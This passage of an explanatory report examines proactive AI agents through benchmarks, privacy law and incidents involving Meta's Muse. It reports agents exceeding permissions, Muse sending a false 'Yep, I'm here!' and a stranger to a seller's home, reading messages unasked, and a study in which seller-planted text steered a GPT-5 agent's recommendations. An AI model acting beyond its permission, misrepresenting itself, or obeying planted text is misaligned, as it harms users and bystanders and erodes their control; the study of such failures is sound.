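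Preparing a draft would avoid much of this, but the models in HALO rarely did. They executed an action in 16.1% of their responses and prepared one in only 4.2%, although the simulated apps offered almost as many commands for preparing (six) as for executing (seven). Gemini 3.1 Pro executed an action in 29.9% of its responses, Claude Opus 5.5 in 15.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10.3%. Execution was most common in social life, at 22.4%, and in work and family matters, at about 21% each, compared with 5.6% in health. These differences partly reflect the scenarios and the actions available in them, but they suggest that the agents acted most often where a mistake would probably affect someone else.

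### Three kinds of mistake

The example of the parent whose flight moved can help separate three faults that are easy to confuse. One is inferring a need that the person doesn't have. Suppose the agent moves her to an earlier flight so that she can attend the concert, although her husband has agreed to go instead. More information, such as a record of their phone call, would have prevented this mistake.

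Now suppose she does want to be at the concert, and the agent books a flight that lands before it starts, but at an airport two hours from the school. The agent inferred her need correctly but chose the wrong action. It could have caught the mistake by checking the route from the airport, but not by learning more about her wishes.

Finally, suppose the agent books the flight she would have picked, although she had told it to ask before changing her travel plans. The agent guessed right but exceeded its permission. She may be pleased this time, but she now knows that it can ignore her instructions. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, people's trust dropped sharply after an agent ignored a similar instruction, even though the calendar entry it added caused no problem.

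A test that checks only whether the result was useful would detect the first two faults but miss the third. Using a more capable model won't necessarily remove the third fault, since a model can predict very well what people want and still act without their consent.

### "Kitchen sneakers"

HALO contains an unusually clear example of an agent exceeding its permission. In one family scenario, the stored authorisation allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 both looked up this restriction. Qwen sent only those two words, and the annotator accepted its response. Claude added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, and the annotator judged the message excessive.

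A user who limits a message to two words may have a reason that isn't in any of the files. The words might be a private signal, or the user might not want the recipient to know where somebody will be on Saturday. The agent can't weigh a reason it doesn't know, so the safe course is to follow the limit, even though the longer message was probably easier to understand. In a reminder to the user, the extra detail might have been an improvement.

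Claude had found the restriction, so more searching would not have prevented the mistake. It was also the better model overall. The same annotator judged both messages, so the difference didn't come from one reviewer being stricter than another. This single example doesn't show that Qwen generally respects limits better, since Claude went too far less often than Qwen across the whole test.

### The keyboard sale

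In the best-known real case, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a second-hand computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026 and let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, handle the inquiries. Meta had announced Muse earlier that month, on 8 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Robb told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, that he had gone into it "like a guinea pig".

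Robb entered his building's address as the pickup location and let Muse reply automatically. Muse negotiated with a buyer, accepted his offer, sent him the address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard. When the buyer messaged from outside, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and said he had not known about the visit.

The buyer waited for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* reports that he had driven for half an hour, and Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* adds that his wife and daughter were with him. He had no reason to suspect that he was negotiating with software, since the messages came from Robb's account and were written in the first person. Robb found out afterwards from Muse. The two men later made amends, but the buyer still knows Robb's address.

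Robb had asked for help with the listing, so Muse's actions were partly prompted. But like an agent that watches an internet bill, it had an ongoing task and chose what to do as messages arrived. Robb says he did not authorise the deal or the visit.

All three faults may have occurred in this conversation. Muse was right that Robb wanted to sell the keyboard, but it acted as if he were at home and ready to meet someone. Its message "Yep, I'm here!" was false, so it would have been wrong to send even if Robb had approved every reply in advance. The dispute with Meta was about whether Muse had also exceeded its permission.

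Accepting an offer led to a pickup, the pickup required an address, and the buyer's arrival required an answer. If the agent had checked with Robb before any one of the earlier steps, it could have saved the buyer the trip. Instead, each reply made sense as a response to the previous message, but the conversation moved further from anything Robb expected.

### What Meta found

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied publicly to Robb and offered to investigate. He said Meta had looked into similar reports before and had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) noted at the time that his reply did not explain what had happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots and account could not prove that Muse had overstepped a permission.

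By 20 October, Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", Singleton said, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could send replies without asking him each time. When he went through the activity with Meta, he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing his address. He had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or letting a buyer come to his building. Robb said Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

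Meta's finding and Robb's complaint can both be right. The controls may have worked exactly as he set them, and he may still not have understood what he was allowing. Singleton's earlier statement is also consistent with this. An agent that asks once and gets permanent approval has asked for permission, even if the user can't foresee what it will do months later.

Grush writes that Muse agreed to a price far outside the range specified for the keyboard. If Robb had given Muse that range, accepting the offer would have broken a direct instruction, and no privacy setting could excuse it. The review's finding about privacy controls doesn't address this, or establish whether an ordinary user would have understood from the prompt that "Allow Always" included the address.

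The most serious open question is whether Muse kept sharing Robb's address after he told it to stop. Robb says it did when he tested it with friends, but this account appears in *Muse Said He Was Home*, from a commentary site, and needs better confirmation. His instruction in the chat may not have changed the reply template or the standing permission. If so, Robb withdrew his consent in the most natural way he could, and it had no effect. That would be harder to defend than the original sale, when Muse at least had an ambiguous permission.

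### Other reports

Reports about other unrequested actions are less detailed. Casey Newton's dot turned down a radio interview because of a scheduling conflict, and in Anthropic's demonstration Duet asked a county office for an inspection after the café owner had approved only the permit fee. Neither action seems to have caused any harm, but as in the keyboard sale, the agent made a commitment to an outsider who would naturally take it as the user's decision.

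Meta's own staff also raised objections before Muse was released, according to TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026). They had reportedly seen the agent get around guardrails, the limits on its behaviour, and expose users' photos, but Meta launched it anyway. These may not all be failures of initiative, because an agent that exposes a photo has acted on a wrong guess only if it shared the photo unasked, not if it was carrying out an explicit request.

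Press coverage often mixes agents that offer help unasked with agents that do assigned jobs. Grush, for example, mentions an AI coding agent that deleted a company's entire database and its backups in nine seconds. That case shows how fast an agent can do lasting damage, but it is weak evidence about unrequested help, because coding agents mostly do jobs a programmer has given them.

Even a complete collection of press reports would be weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. People reportedly downloaded Muse 3 million times in its first week (Arntz, 2026, *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*). If one download in 10,000 had led to a serious unrequested action, there would have been 300 incidents, compared with three at a rate of one in a million. A handful of news stories is compatible with either rate, because most people have no audience and don't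 contact a journalist after such an incident.

Nobody knows the right denominator either. Many people who download an app barely use it, and only some of the rest sell things on Marketplace. The numerator is uncertain too, because some users never discover what their agent did. If the buyer had turned back halfway and Muse had not mentioned him, Robb might never have heard about the sale.

Singleton's reference to similar reports suggests that there had been several, but outsiders can't calculate a rate without knowing how many there were and how Meta investigated them. HALO's scenarios are invented, so they can't be used to calculate one either.

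### Why a permission can surprise the person who gave it

When people give a general permission, they tend to think of typical cases. Someone who allows an agent to answer buyers probably imagines it being asked whether the keyboard is still available or whether the keys stick. But the permission also covers unusual cases. Arntz warns that an agent allowed to answer messages by itself may treat that permission as consent to reveal private details or agree to a meeting in person.

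A single permission to send messages can cover messages with very different consequences. "It's still available" commits the seller to almost nothing. "You can have it for that price" may commit him to a sale, and "Come to this address tonight" invites a stranger to his home.

Robb had also given the agent two permissions that were harmless on their own. It could enter a pickup address, which is sensible if the seller decides who receives it, and send automatic replies, which is sensible if they contain nothing private. Together, these permissions let the agent send his address to people he had never heard of. A user who reviews permissions one by one can easily miss such combinations, and there are far more of them when an agent has access to thousands of apps.

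An older Marketplace feature avoided most of these problems by doing less. PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* describes automatic replies that sellers could preview and edit while creating a listing. The replies went out when a buyer asked whether the item was still available, so the seller knew both the question and the answer in advance. Muse can handle many more conversations, but only because nobody has to foresee them.

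Muse is more careful with purchases. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* explains that each of Muse's payment methods shows the user an "Allow" or "Deny" choice before going ahead. This protects people when the agent spends their money, but a seller can also lose money if the agent accepts a bad offer in a message. A safeguard designed around payments also won't stop the agent from sharing someone's address.

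Standing permissions are useful because they spare people constant prompts. If Muse had asked about every message, Robb might as well have answered the buyers himself, and a person who receives dozens of prompts a day will probably stop reading them. Robb was content for Muse to answer inquiries by itself, but he wanted it to ask him when a conversation turned into a deal or a visit, where a mistake does much more harm.

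### Who answers for the result?

The user usually has to deal with the consequences first. The buyer had received messages from Robb's account, so he had reason to be angry with Robb. Meta talked to Robb about what went wrong, but its finding was in effect that he had permitted the sale. According to EconoTimes, Meta says that Muse's controls let people manage permissions and review what the agent has done. This leaves users largely responsible for setting the right limits in advance and noticing mistakes afterwards.

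Grush expects users to be held fully accountable for their agents' errors, as lawyers and teachers have been when they relied on false information from AI. Robb's case is somewhat different, because he never saw the messages that Muse sent in his name, while a lawyer who submits an invented court case could have read the document before signing it. But it was Robb, not the buyer, who chose to let Muse send messages without asking him first.

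The law offers users limited help. In discussing errors and recourse when AI agents make transactions, Consumer Reports treats the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, as part of the legal framework. Under the Act, a person's software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. The Act also lets individuals undo some mistakes, but only those they make while dealing with someone else's software, and only if that software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. This helps a customer who orders 100 keyboards instead of 10 from an automated shop, but it doesn't obviously help a seller whose own agent accepts too low a price.

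Robb's sale took place in Canada, so the American Act would not govern it, and nobody appears to have taken the matter to court. The product's terms can divide responsibility between Meta and the person who uses Muse, but the buyer had no part in that agreement. If he had wanted compensation for an hour's driving, he would have had to ask Robb, who didn't know he was coming, or Meta, whose software he had been talking to without realizing it.

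## What does an agent that is always watching put at risk?

Muse caused trouble for the keyboard buyer by sending messages. An agent can also harm people just by reading their messages, even if all its guesses about what they need are right and it never acts on them. To anticipate needs, it has to observe far more than it will ever use, including information about people who never chose to use the agent. The more it knows about someone, the more persuasive its suggestions can be, including suggestions that serve somebody else's interests.

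### More accuracy, less privacy

An agent usually guesses better when it has more context. ContextAgent missed fewer needs when it had a persona. The parent whose flight moved would get better help from an agent that had also read her husband's texts and listened to their phone call, but she and her husband would lose some of their privacy.

Giving a model everything doesn't work well, though. In PIRA-Bench, GPT-5.2 became far more precise when Chai and colleagues removed the irrelevant screens. An agent could therefore, in principle, be accurate with much less data. But something has to look through the data to find out what is irrelevant, so an agent that searches forty emails for the one from the airline still reads the other 39.

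Developers can reduce the conflict by processing data on the person's own phone or computer. The raw record then never reaches a company's servers, where employees or hackers might see it or a court might order its release. But a phone or laptop can only run a fairly small model. In HALO, annotators accepted far fewer responses from Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough for a good laptop, than from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google runs in its data centres. The Qwen model is also older, so size is only part of the reason. An agent that runs locally also still has to send a traveller's details to the airline to book a flight.

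Another option is to delete data quickly, so that less is available to a thief or to a former partner who knows the password. But the agent then loses anything it could only learn over time. With a 30-day memory, it can't learn a mother's birthday from last year's messages. The models in *π-Bench* also met fewer unstated requirements without the earlier sessions. Deletion also has to cover the agent's conclusions. An agent that erases a clinic's email but keeps a note that the user is having fertility treatment still holds the most private information from that email.

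An agent can also collect less data. ProAgent takes fewer pictures when little seems to be happening, but this risks missing a need that arises between them. Even at its slow rate, the camera takes 960 pictures in 16 waking hours, and these will include many strangers. A camera that stays off until the wearer presses a button would be far more private, but it would make the agent reactive again, because the wearer would have to notice the need first.

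### The column idea

These measures might not have prevented the best-known privacy complaint about a proactive agent. In September 2026, Jason Aten, a writer for the business magazine *Inc.*, was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles. Moments later, Muse sent Aten a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to compile research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. "I never gave it permission to read my messages," Aten wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*.

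This was an excellent guess, because Aten writes columns, had one due on Monday, and had just been talking about a suitable subject. Annotators who saw only the suggestion might well have accepted it, and a benchmark would then have counted it as warranted help. Precision and recall measure whether a person wanted help, not whether the agent worked out the need from information it wasn't supposed to have.

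When Aten asked Muse how it knew, Muse first said it had read his notifications. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, considers this a clear case of a model making something up. Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, denied that Muse had read the messages without consent. According to Stone, Muse needs two permissions to read them, as Heer (2026) explains in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*. One is Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that opens almost all of a computer's files to an app. The other is Muse's own Messages Connector. Aten says he explicitly declined to connect Messages, but found it enabled when he checked the settings afterwards.

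Independent tests support part of Meta's account. Reece, a software developer, wrote code that tried to open the Messages database on his own Mac, and the system blocked it. When he tried to reach the database through another app that already had Full Disk Access, he got a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, recorded Muse's installation and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, thinks Muse probably asked for the access and that Aten either forgot or didn't understand what he was agreeing to.

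This seems the most likely explanation of how Muse got access to the files, but it doesn't settle the whole dispute. Anyone with a Mac can test Apple's setting, but the Messages Connector is part of Muse, and the tests don't explain why Aten found it enabled after, by his account, he had declined it. Heer also reads a later article by Aten as suggesting that Muse could still read Aten's messages after he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again. Heer thinks this could indicate a security flaw in the Mac. Alternatively, Muse might have been using a copy it had already made, because turning off a permission stops an app from reading new data but doesn't delete what it has collected.

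As with Matt Robb's "Allow Always" setting, the controls may have worked as designed while the user misunderstood them. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, explains that many people assume Apple protects them on a Mac as it does on an iPhone. Someone who agrees to everything an iPhone app asks for still can't give it access to their encrypted messages. On a Mac, the same person gives the app access to nearly everything on the disk.

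Even a careful user has few good choices. Tsai points out that Full Disk Access is all or nothing, so a person who wants help with email also has to expose messages and browsing history. The Mac also doesn't show which files an app has opened. Aten found out that Muse had read his messages only because its suggestion was so specific. A vague idea for an article about iPhones could have come from the news, and if Muse had read the same messages and suggested nothing, he would probably never have known. An agent that makes fewer suggestions interrupts people less, but it can also make it harder for them to notice how much it reads.

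In November, Reuters reported similar complaints from Meta's own employees. One said that Muse had sent a reminder to her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). This guess may also have been right, since there was presumably a message to answer. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between two devices, but software with enough access to either device can read them there.

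*An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the employees also described Muse posting bank balances and inventing purchases, and that Meta called the cases isolated incidents. A few internal posts can't show how common such cases are. But Meta's employees probably understand Muse better than most customers do, so behaviour that surprises them is likely to surprise other people too.

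### People who never agreed

Aten had at least installed Muse, but Robles and the editor had no say in what it could read on Aten's computer, and the employee's sister had written to her on a service known for its privacy. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse may store information about friends, relatives and other contacts, with no way for them to opt out. Direct messages always involve at least one other person, and Muse has begun to appear in some users' direct messages on Instagram, according to TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs*.

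Agents that read messages can affect most people even if few people use them. Suppose one person in ten lets an agent read all their messages, and someone regularly writes to 20 people. If those 20 are a random sample, the chance that at least one of them has such an agent is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only one person in a hundred has one, the chance is still 18%. Refusing to use an agent therefore protects a person's own files, but other people's agents may still read the messages that person sends.

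Heer reasonably objects that this problem is older than AI agents. By default, an iPhone's online backup includes the owner's messages in a form that Apple can decrypt. Someone who turns on stronger encryption is still exposed if the people they write to have not. An agent adds to the problem by drawing conclusions from the messages. Suppose a woman texts a friend that she can't come to dinner on Friday because she has to be at the hospital. The friend's agent usefully offers to move the dinner, but also records that she may be ill, when in fact she is visiting a colleague. The friend could correct the record if he looked at it, but the woman doesn't know it exists.

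Children have even less control. A parent's mailbox may contain school reports, doctors' appointments and messages about other people's children. The agent needs some of this, since a school newsletter may be its only way to learn about a concert. A microphone or camera glasses in the home also pick up what the children say and do. By the time a child is old enough to object, the agent may have years of data about them. Excluding children from the agent's memory would avoid this but make the agent much less useful to parents, who probably have more appointments to track than most people.

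### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to what individuals do with data purely for personal or household purposes, so someone who keeps a friend's messages has no duties under it. This exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means of processing the data, and it doesn't always cover individuals. In the 2014 Ryneš case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man whose home security camera also filmed the street could not rely on the exemption. By the same reasoning, a person who wears recording glasses in public may have legal duties towards the people they film.

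Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the data it needs for a specified purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. An agent that watches constantly is hard to fit into these rules because nobody knows in advance which messages will matter. If "anticipating the user's needs" counted as a specific enough purpose, it could justify collecting almost anything.

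The company also needs a legal basis for processing the data of people who aren't its customers. A user can't consent on behalf of a sister who sends them a message. The company could argue that it has a legitimate interest in reading the message. The GDPR allows processing on that basis unless the sister's rights and interests outweigh the company's, particularly if she is a child. But a legitimate interest isn't enough for data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, which generally require explicit consent or another narrow exception. An agent that reads all of someone's messages will almost certainly come across such data.

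A company that obtains data about someone from another source normally has to inform them within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company could argue that contacting everyone who has ever written to one of its users would take too much effort. The people with the most reason to object might then never learn that they can.

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers only some of what an always-watching agent can learn about a child. It requires verifiable parental consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows the child is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, says it covers information collected *from* children, not information about them that comes from adults. The Act can therefore cover a recording of a child talking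 to an agent, but it does not cover a school's email about the same child in a parent's mailbox.

The FTC has already dealt with simpler cases. Heer compares the Muse dispute with that of Path, a social networking app whose data collection was exposed in 2012. According to the FTC, Path collected users' address books even when they had not chosen to look for friends among their contacts, and collected data from about 3,000 children without parental consent. Path settled in 2013 and paid $800,000 over the children's data. The complaint about address books was that Path had misled its users, not that it had violated any right of the people listed in them.

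In a later case, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely and of failing to delete data when parents asked. Amazon disputed the claims but agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million. Amended federal rules, which most companies had to follow by April 2026, now expressly forbid keeping children's data indefinitely. A long memory is more useful to a proactive agent than it was to Alexa, so the agent's developer has a stronger reason to keep data for as long as the rules might allow.

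On 2 October 2026, Apple said it would require "very explicit user action" before an app can get Full Disk Access. In the notice, which Gruber reproduces, Apple didn't name Muse but warned that such access can also "compromise the privacy of the people users are communicating with." A clearer warning might have helped Aten, but it wouldn't have helped Robles, because the decision would still have been Aten's alone. Tsai adds that many people install an agent because they want it to search their mail or messages. Unless Apple lets them share only some of their data, the warning will either deter them from using the agent or leave them as exposed as before.

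Apple also competes with these agents. Heer expects it to exempt Siri from the requests that other companies' software must make, and worries that platform owners could use privacy as an argument against competitors. According to Gruber, the EU wants to use the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large technology platforms, to make Apple open iPhone messages to other companies' apps. European competition law may therefore require Apple to share those messages, while European privacy law limits what an agent's developer may do with them.

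### Whose interest does a suggestion serve?

When an agent speaks first, it chooses the subject, which a person asking for help would choose, and usually the options as well. Suppose an agent reminds a man that his mother's birthday is on Thursday and offers to send a $60 bouquet from a particular florist. He can refuse, but he is now deciding whether to buy those flowers. He might have preferred to visit her, and would perhaps have thought of it if the agent had mentioned only the date.

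*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a seller can exploit this position. Simulated users asked an agent to help them choose among three options, for example in shopping or travel. The seller of one option controlled only the material about its own product, and in some runs it planted text there to steer the agent. The seller could not see the user's data or change the agent's permissions. The agent ran on GPT-5, and six other language-model set-ups took turns as the user.

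The planted text made users choose the seller's option more often than neutral material did in all 18 combinations of three test environments and six simulated users. The average increase was 77.4 percentage points in one environment, 47.0 in another and 33.7 in the third.

The agent did not have to lie. The option always met the user's basic requirements, although in a third of the tests it was worse than the alternatives in quality and price. The seller knew nothing about the user, but the agent had legitimate access to the user's preferences and past experience, and used them to explain why the product was a good fit. Correctly linking the proposal to the user's situation mattered more than adding detail about it, so the knowledge that helps an agent give good advice also makes its bad advice more convincing.

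In longer conversations, the seller's goal could keep influencing how the agent responded to objections, even when the user did not agree in the end. If a person declines the bouquet, for example, the agent might suggest a smaller one from the same florist.

All the users in this study were language models, so the percentages don't predict how often people would give in. PARE-Bench showed that simulated users can differ a lot in how readily they accept the same assistant's proposals. Newer assistants may also resist planted text better than GPT-5. Still, the effect went in the same direction for all six simulated users, so it is unlikely that one unusually trusting model produced it. The main test began with a decision that the user had handed to the agent, so it is better evidence that a seller can influence which product an agent recommends than that a seller can make the agent bring up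 a purchase unprompted.

Some evidence suggests that assistants can also influence people. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted the views people expressed. They also cite 2026 work in which assistants instructed to promote products influenced people's choices. The promotional goal was part of those assistants, whereas the sellers in the October study could only influence the assistant from outside.

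Companies could also steer their own agents for profit. Meta has a motive to do so, since it reportedly plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would use people's interactions with its earlier assistant, including those through the microphones in its Ray-Ban glasses, as advertising signals. Meta said no ads would appear in the conversations themselves.

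That policy concerned a different product, and neither it nor a motive establishes that Meta uses the private messages Muse reads for advertising, or that Muse favours shops that pay Meta. Reece cautions that many people still believe Instagram listens through their phone's microphone to choose ads, although he knows of nothing to support it. Researchers could test whether Muse favours shops that pay Meta by giving it the same need many times and offering equally good products, only some of which earn Meta a commission. They would have to know which sellers pay. They would also have to check whether Muse leaves out suggestions such as borrowing a drill from a neighbour, since a company that earns money from purchases has little reason to have its agent suggest alternatives to buying.

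Meta's stated safeguards deal mainly with what Muse may access and do. According to Axios, users can let Muse read data without changing it, and can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Sentinel, the guard agent, can allow an action Muse proposes, block it, or send it to the user for approval. Meta's executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small action may start agreeing by reflex, so Muse carries out lower-risk tasks without asking again once the user has authorised them.

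Narrow, temporary permissions limit how much an agent can learn about a person and their friends, if people understand and use them. Approval is a weaker protection against steering, because in every success that Wang and colleagues counted for the seller, the user had explicitly chosen its option. The man who approves the bouquet can check the price and delivery date, but not which florists the agent left out or whether a florist planted the text that led to the suggestion.

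## What makes proactive help less intrusive?

Developers have five main ways to make an agent's interruptions more welcome. The agent can prepare help in the background, offer it with less conspicuous signals, follow rules that the user sets in advance, learn from the user's reactions, and ask before it acts. The evidence that these methods work is limited. Researchers tested background preparation and learning from reactions only on simulated users, and they tried less conspicuous signals with 10 people and user-set rules with 16. Dots, Muse and Claude Duet all ask for approval before some actions, but each request is itself an interruption. Permissions limit what an agent can read and do, but they don't make its interruptions more welcome.

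### Preparing in the background

An agent can do much of its work without contacting anyone. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) explains that between conversations a dot can look through the user's connected apps, but only with tools that can't change anything. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's launch announcement. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it. He presumably had little to do except check the invoice.

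ProAct, the system that *Anticipate and Learn* tested in May 2026, uses the pauses in a conversation in a similar way. After each answer, it predicts up to three things the user may need next, based on the conversation and its memory of the user. It scores each prediction from 0 to 100 on how relevant it is to the user, how much the agent still has to find out, how much the research would add to its memory, and how soon the user will need it. If the average is at least 60, ProAct does the research and writes a short note with its sources.

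Suppose a user has just asked ProAct to schedule a project review for the next morning. ProAct predicts that the user will need slides. This need scores 95, 80, 90 and 95, an average of 90, so ProAct drafts an outline. A meeting agenda averages only about 54, because templates from earlier meetings mostly cover it, so ProAct leaves it for later.

ProAct can send a finished note at once, keep it for a later answer, or store it silently. To decide, it scores each note by subtracting the estimated disruption from the estimated value and adding 50. A score above 40 qualifies for a notification, so a note can qualify even if its estimated disruption exceeds its estimated value by nearly 10 points. However, ProAct sends only the highest-scoring note from each pause.

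The test used 200 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the users. It compared ProAct with an assistant that did nothing during pauses and one that did research without predicting what the user would need.

| | No preparation | Research without prediction | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until all essential needs were met | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
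| Predictable needs met before the user asked | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Extra tokens per conversation | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

ProAct needed 14.8% fewer turns than the assistant without preparation, and its users had to ask 11.7% less often, or about one question fewer per conversation. Research without prediction achieved almost nothing, so the benefit came from working on the right questions. When one user asked about the interest rate on a savings account, ProAct added that the account had no monthly fee or minimum deposit. Adding prepared facts to an answer is probably the least intrusive way to deliver them, because the user is already reading.

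But ProAct also made some conversations worse. In 6 of the 200 scenarios (3%), it met fewer of the essential needs than the assistant without preparation. In one scenario about museum conservation, the unprepared assistant met all 14 needs and ProAct met only 7, because the extra material displaced what the user had asked for. ProAct anticipated at least one need in 192 scenarios, but in 82 of these (43%) the user had to ask at least as often as with the unprepared assistant. Sometimes the information came too late, or the user would have asked for it in the same message anyway.

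The main drawback is the amount of computing required. ProAct used about 112,000 extra tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to save roughly one question. On a subset of 50 scenarios, raising the search budget from 4 to 16 increased the share of predictable needs ProAct anticipated from 25% to 43%, but the number of questions didn't fall steadily. Dots also need a lot of computing. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as one reason for first limiting them to Pro subscribers.

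The test used simulated users and measured their effort only by the number of questions they had to ask, so an answer could include three extra facts, or even double in length, without increasing the measured effort. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study preferred help that an agent had prepared overnight, but nobody has tested whether people would find ProAct's fuller answers less tiring than asking one more question.

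### A less conspicuous signal

A spoken offer of help that is convenient in an empty kitchen can be embarrassing in a museum. In *Sensible Agent*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for augmented-reality headsets, which display digital images over the wearer's view. The assistant adapts both what it offers and how it offers it.

The team first collected 960 responses from 40 people about the help they would want in six everyday activities. Each activity came in several versions, such as eating out alone or with company. People could choose a yes-or-no question, a list of options or just an icon. Yes-or-no questions made up 48% of choices under time pressure, lists made up half in unfamiliar places, and icons made up 40% in socially sensitive situations. People largely stuck to one format in only 23 of the 240 combinations of person and activity, so a single fixed setting would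 suit few people.

Sensible Agent gives a language model a description of the situation and six worked examples. The model chooses what to offer, in what format, and whether to use sound, images or both. A visitor in a crowded, noisy museum gets a small icon that leads to more information about a painting. A shopper rushing through a familiar grocery store hears an offer to read out the shopping list. The wearer can reply by nodding, giving a thumbs-up, looking at an option, humming or saying a word.

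In the user study, ten people from the researchers' own organisation tried Sensible Agent and a voice assistant that waited for a spoken request.

| | Sensible Agent | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 20.6 | 43.3 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 21.1 | 65.0 |
| Time per interaction | 28.5 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| Preference (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |

People found Sensible Agent much less mentally demanding, although each exchange took 12 seconds longer because the agent made a suggestion and then waited for a reply. One participant liked that they "didn't even have to think to ask." Frustration is closer to intrusiveness than mental demand is, and its ratings did not differ significantly, but a study of ten people could easily miss a real difference.

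The experiment hardly tested unwanted help. Participants tapped the headset when they were ready, and the experimenter then triggered the agent, so nobody received an offer while busy with something else. The experiment also compared a proactive assistant with a reactive one, rather than a discreet offer with a conspicuous one. It shows that nodding at a suggestion can be easier than phrasing a request, but not how much of the improvement came from the choice of signal.

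Discreet signals can require extra effort from the user. One participant needed three seconds to work out what an icon meant. The headset selected an option when the wearer looked at it for 3.5 seconds. Five participants reported that this conflicted with reading the panel, so they looked away to avoid choosing something by accident.

### Rules that the user sets

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* studied an experimental text editor that combined a discreet signal with rules that people wrote themselves. Sixteen employees of a large software company used the editor for work documents, stories and personal writing over a week. They created AI "partners" and chose each one's role, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and when it should step in.

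The timing rule combined a trigger with a condition written in ordinary language. The trigger could be a five-second pause, the end of a sentence or selected text. The condition could be, for example, that the writer had presented only one side of an argument. After each trigger, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared the draft and the last 15 seconds of typing with the conditions, and activated at most two partners. Each partner appeared as a small tag in the margin, which faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it. Clicking the tag opened a suggestion, and the writer could then ask the partner to write or revise the text.

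The editor made 1,100 offers in 66 writing sessions averaging 17 minutes, or about one offer a minute. The writers ignored 58% of the offers.

| Trigger | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Asked the AI to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Even with an offer of help every minute, the writers rated the timing 7.9 out of 10 on average and the helpfulness 8.1, probably because they could refuse an offer effortlessly by continuing to type. One said, "When I didn't want them, it kind of disappeared."

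The results also suggest that selected text is a better trigger for offering help than a pause. The writers ignored offers after pauses most often, since someone who has stopped typing may be stuck or may be thinking hard. Selecting text is a much clearer sign that a person wants to do something with it. The writers seem to have treated triggers as rough indications. They switched on all three for 31 of their 54 partners and used the written conditions to be more specific. A phone setting that allows interruptions "only when I'm not typing" would leave out the more specific conditions that these writers cared about.

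The writers preferred suggestions phrased as questions, which left the decision to them. But questions worked badly when a writer lacked the knowledge to answer them. One objected that "you actually have to tell me what I missed".

Setting up rules takes work, and people can't foresee everything. The participants had an hour of training before they started. They used 35 of the 54 partners in only one session, so a rule for one piece of writing often didn't suit the next. One writer noticed that a partner didn't step in when it should have. Someone who had to write rules for their email, calendar, shopping and family life would probably give up and keep the default settings.

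The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that offers made under the writers' own rules were less intrusive than offers made under standard ones. All the participants already used AI for writing at least once a week. The researchers also asked them to keep confidential work out of the editor, which probably excluded the documents where an interruption would have bothered them most.

### Learning from reactions

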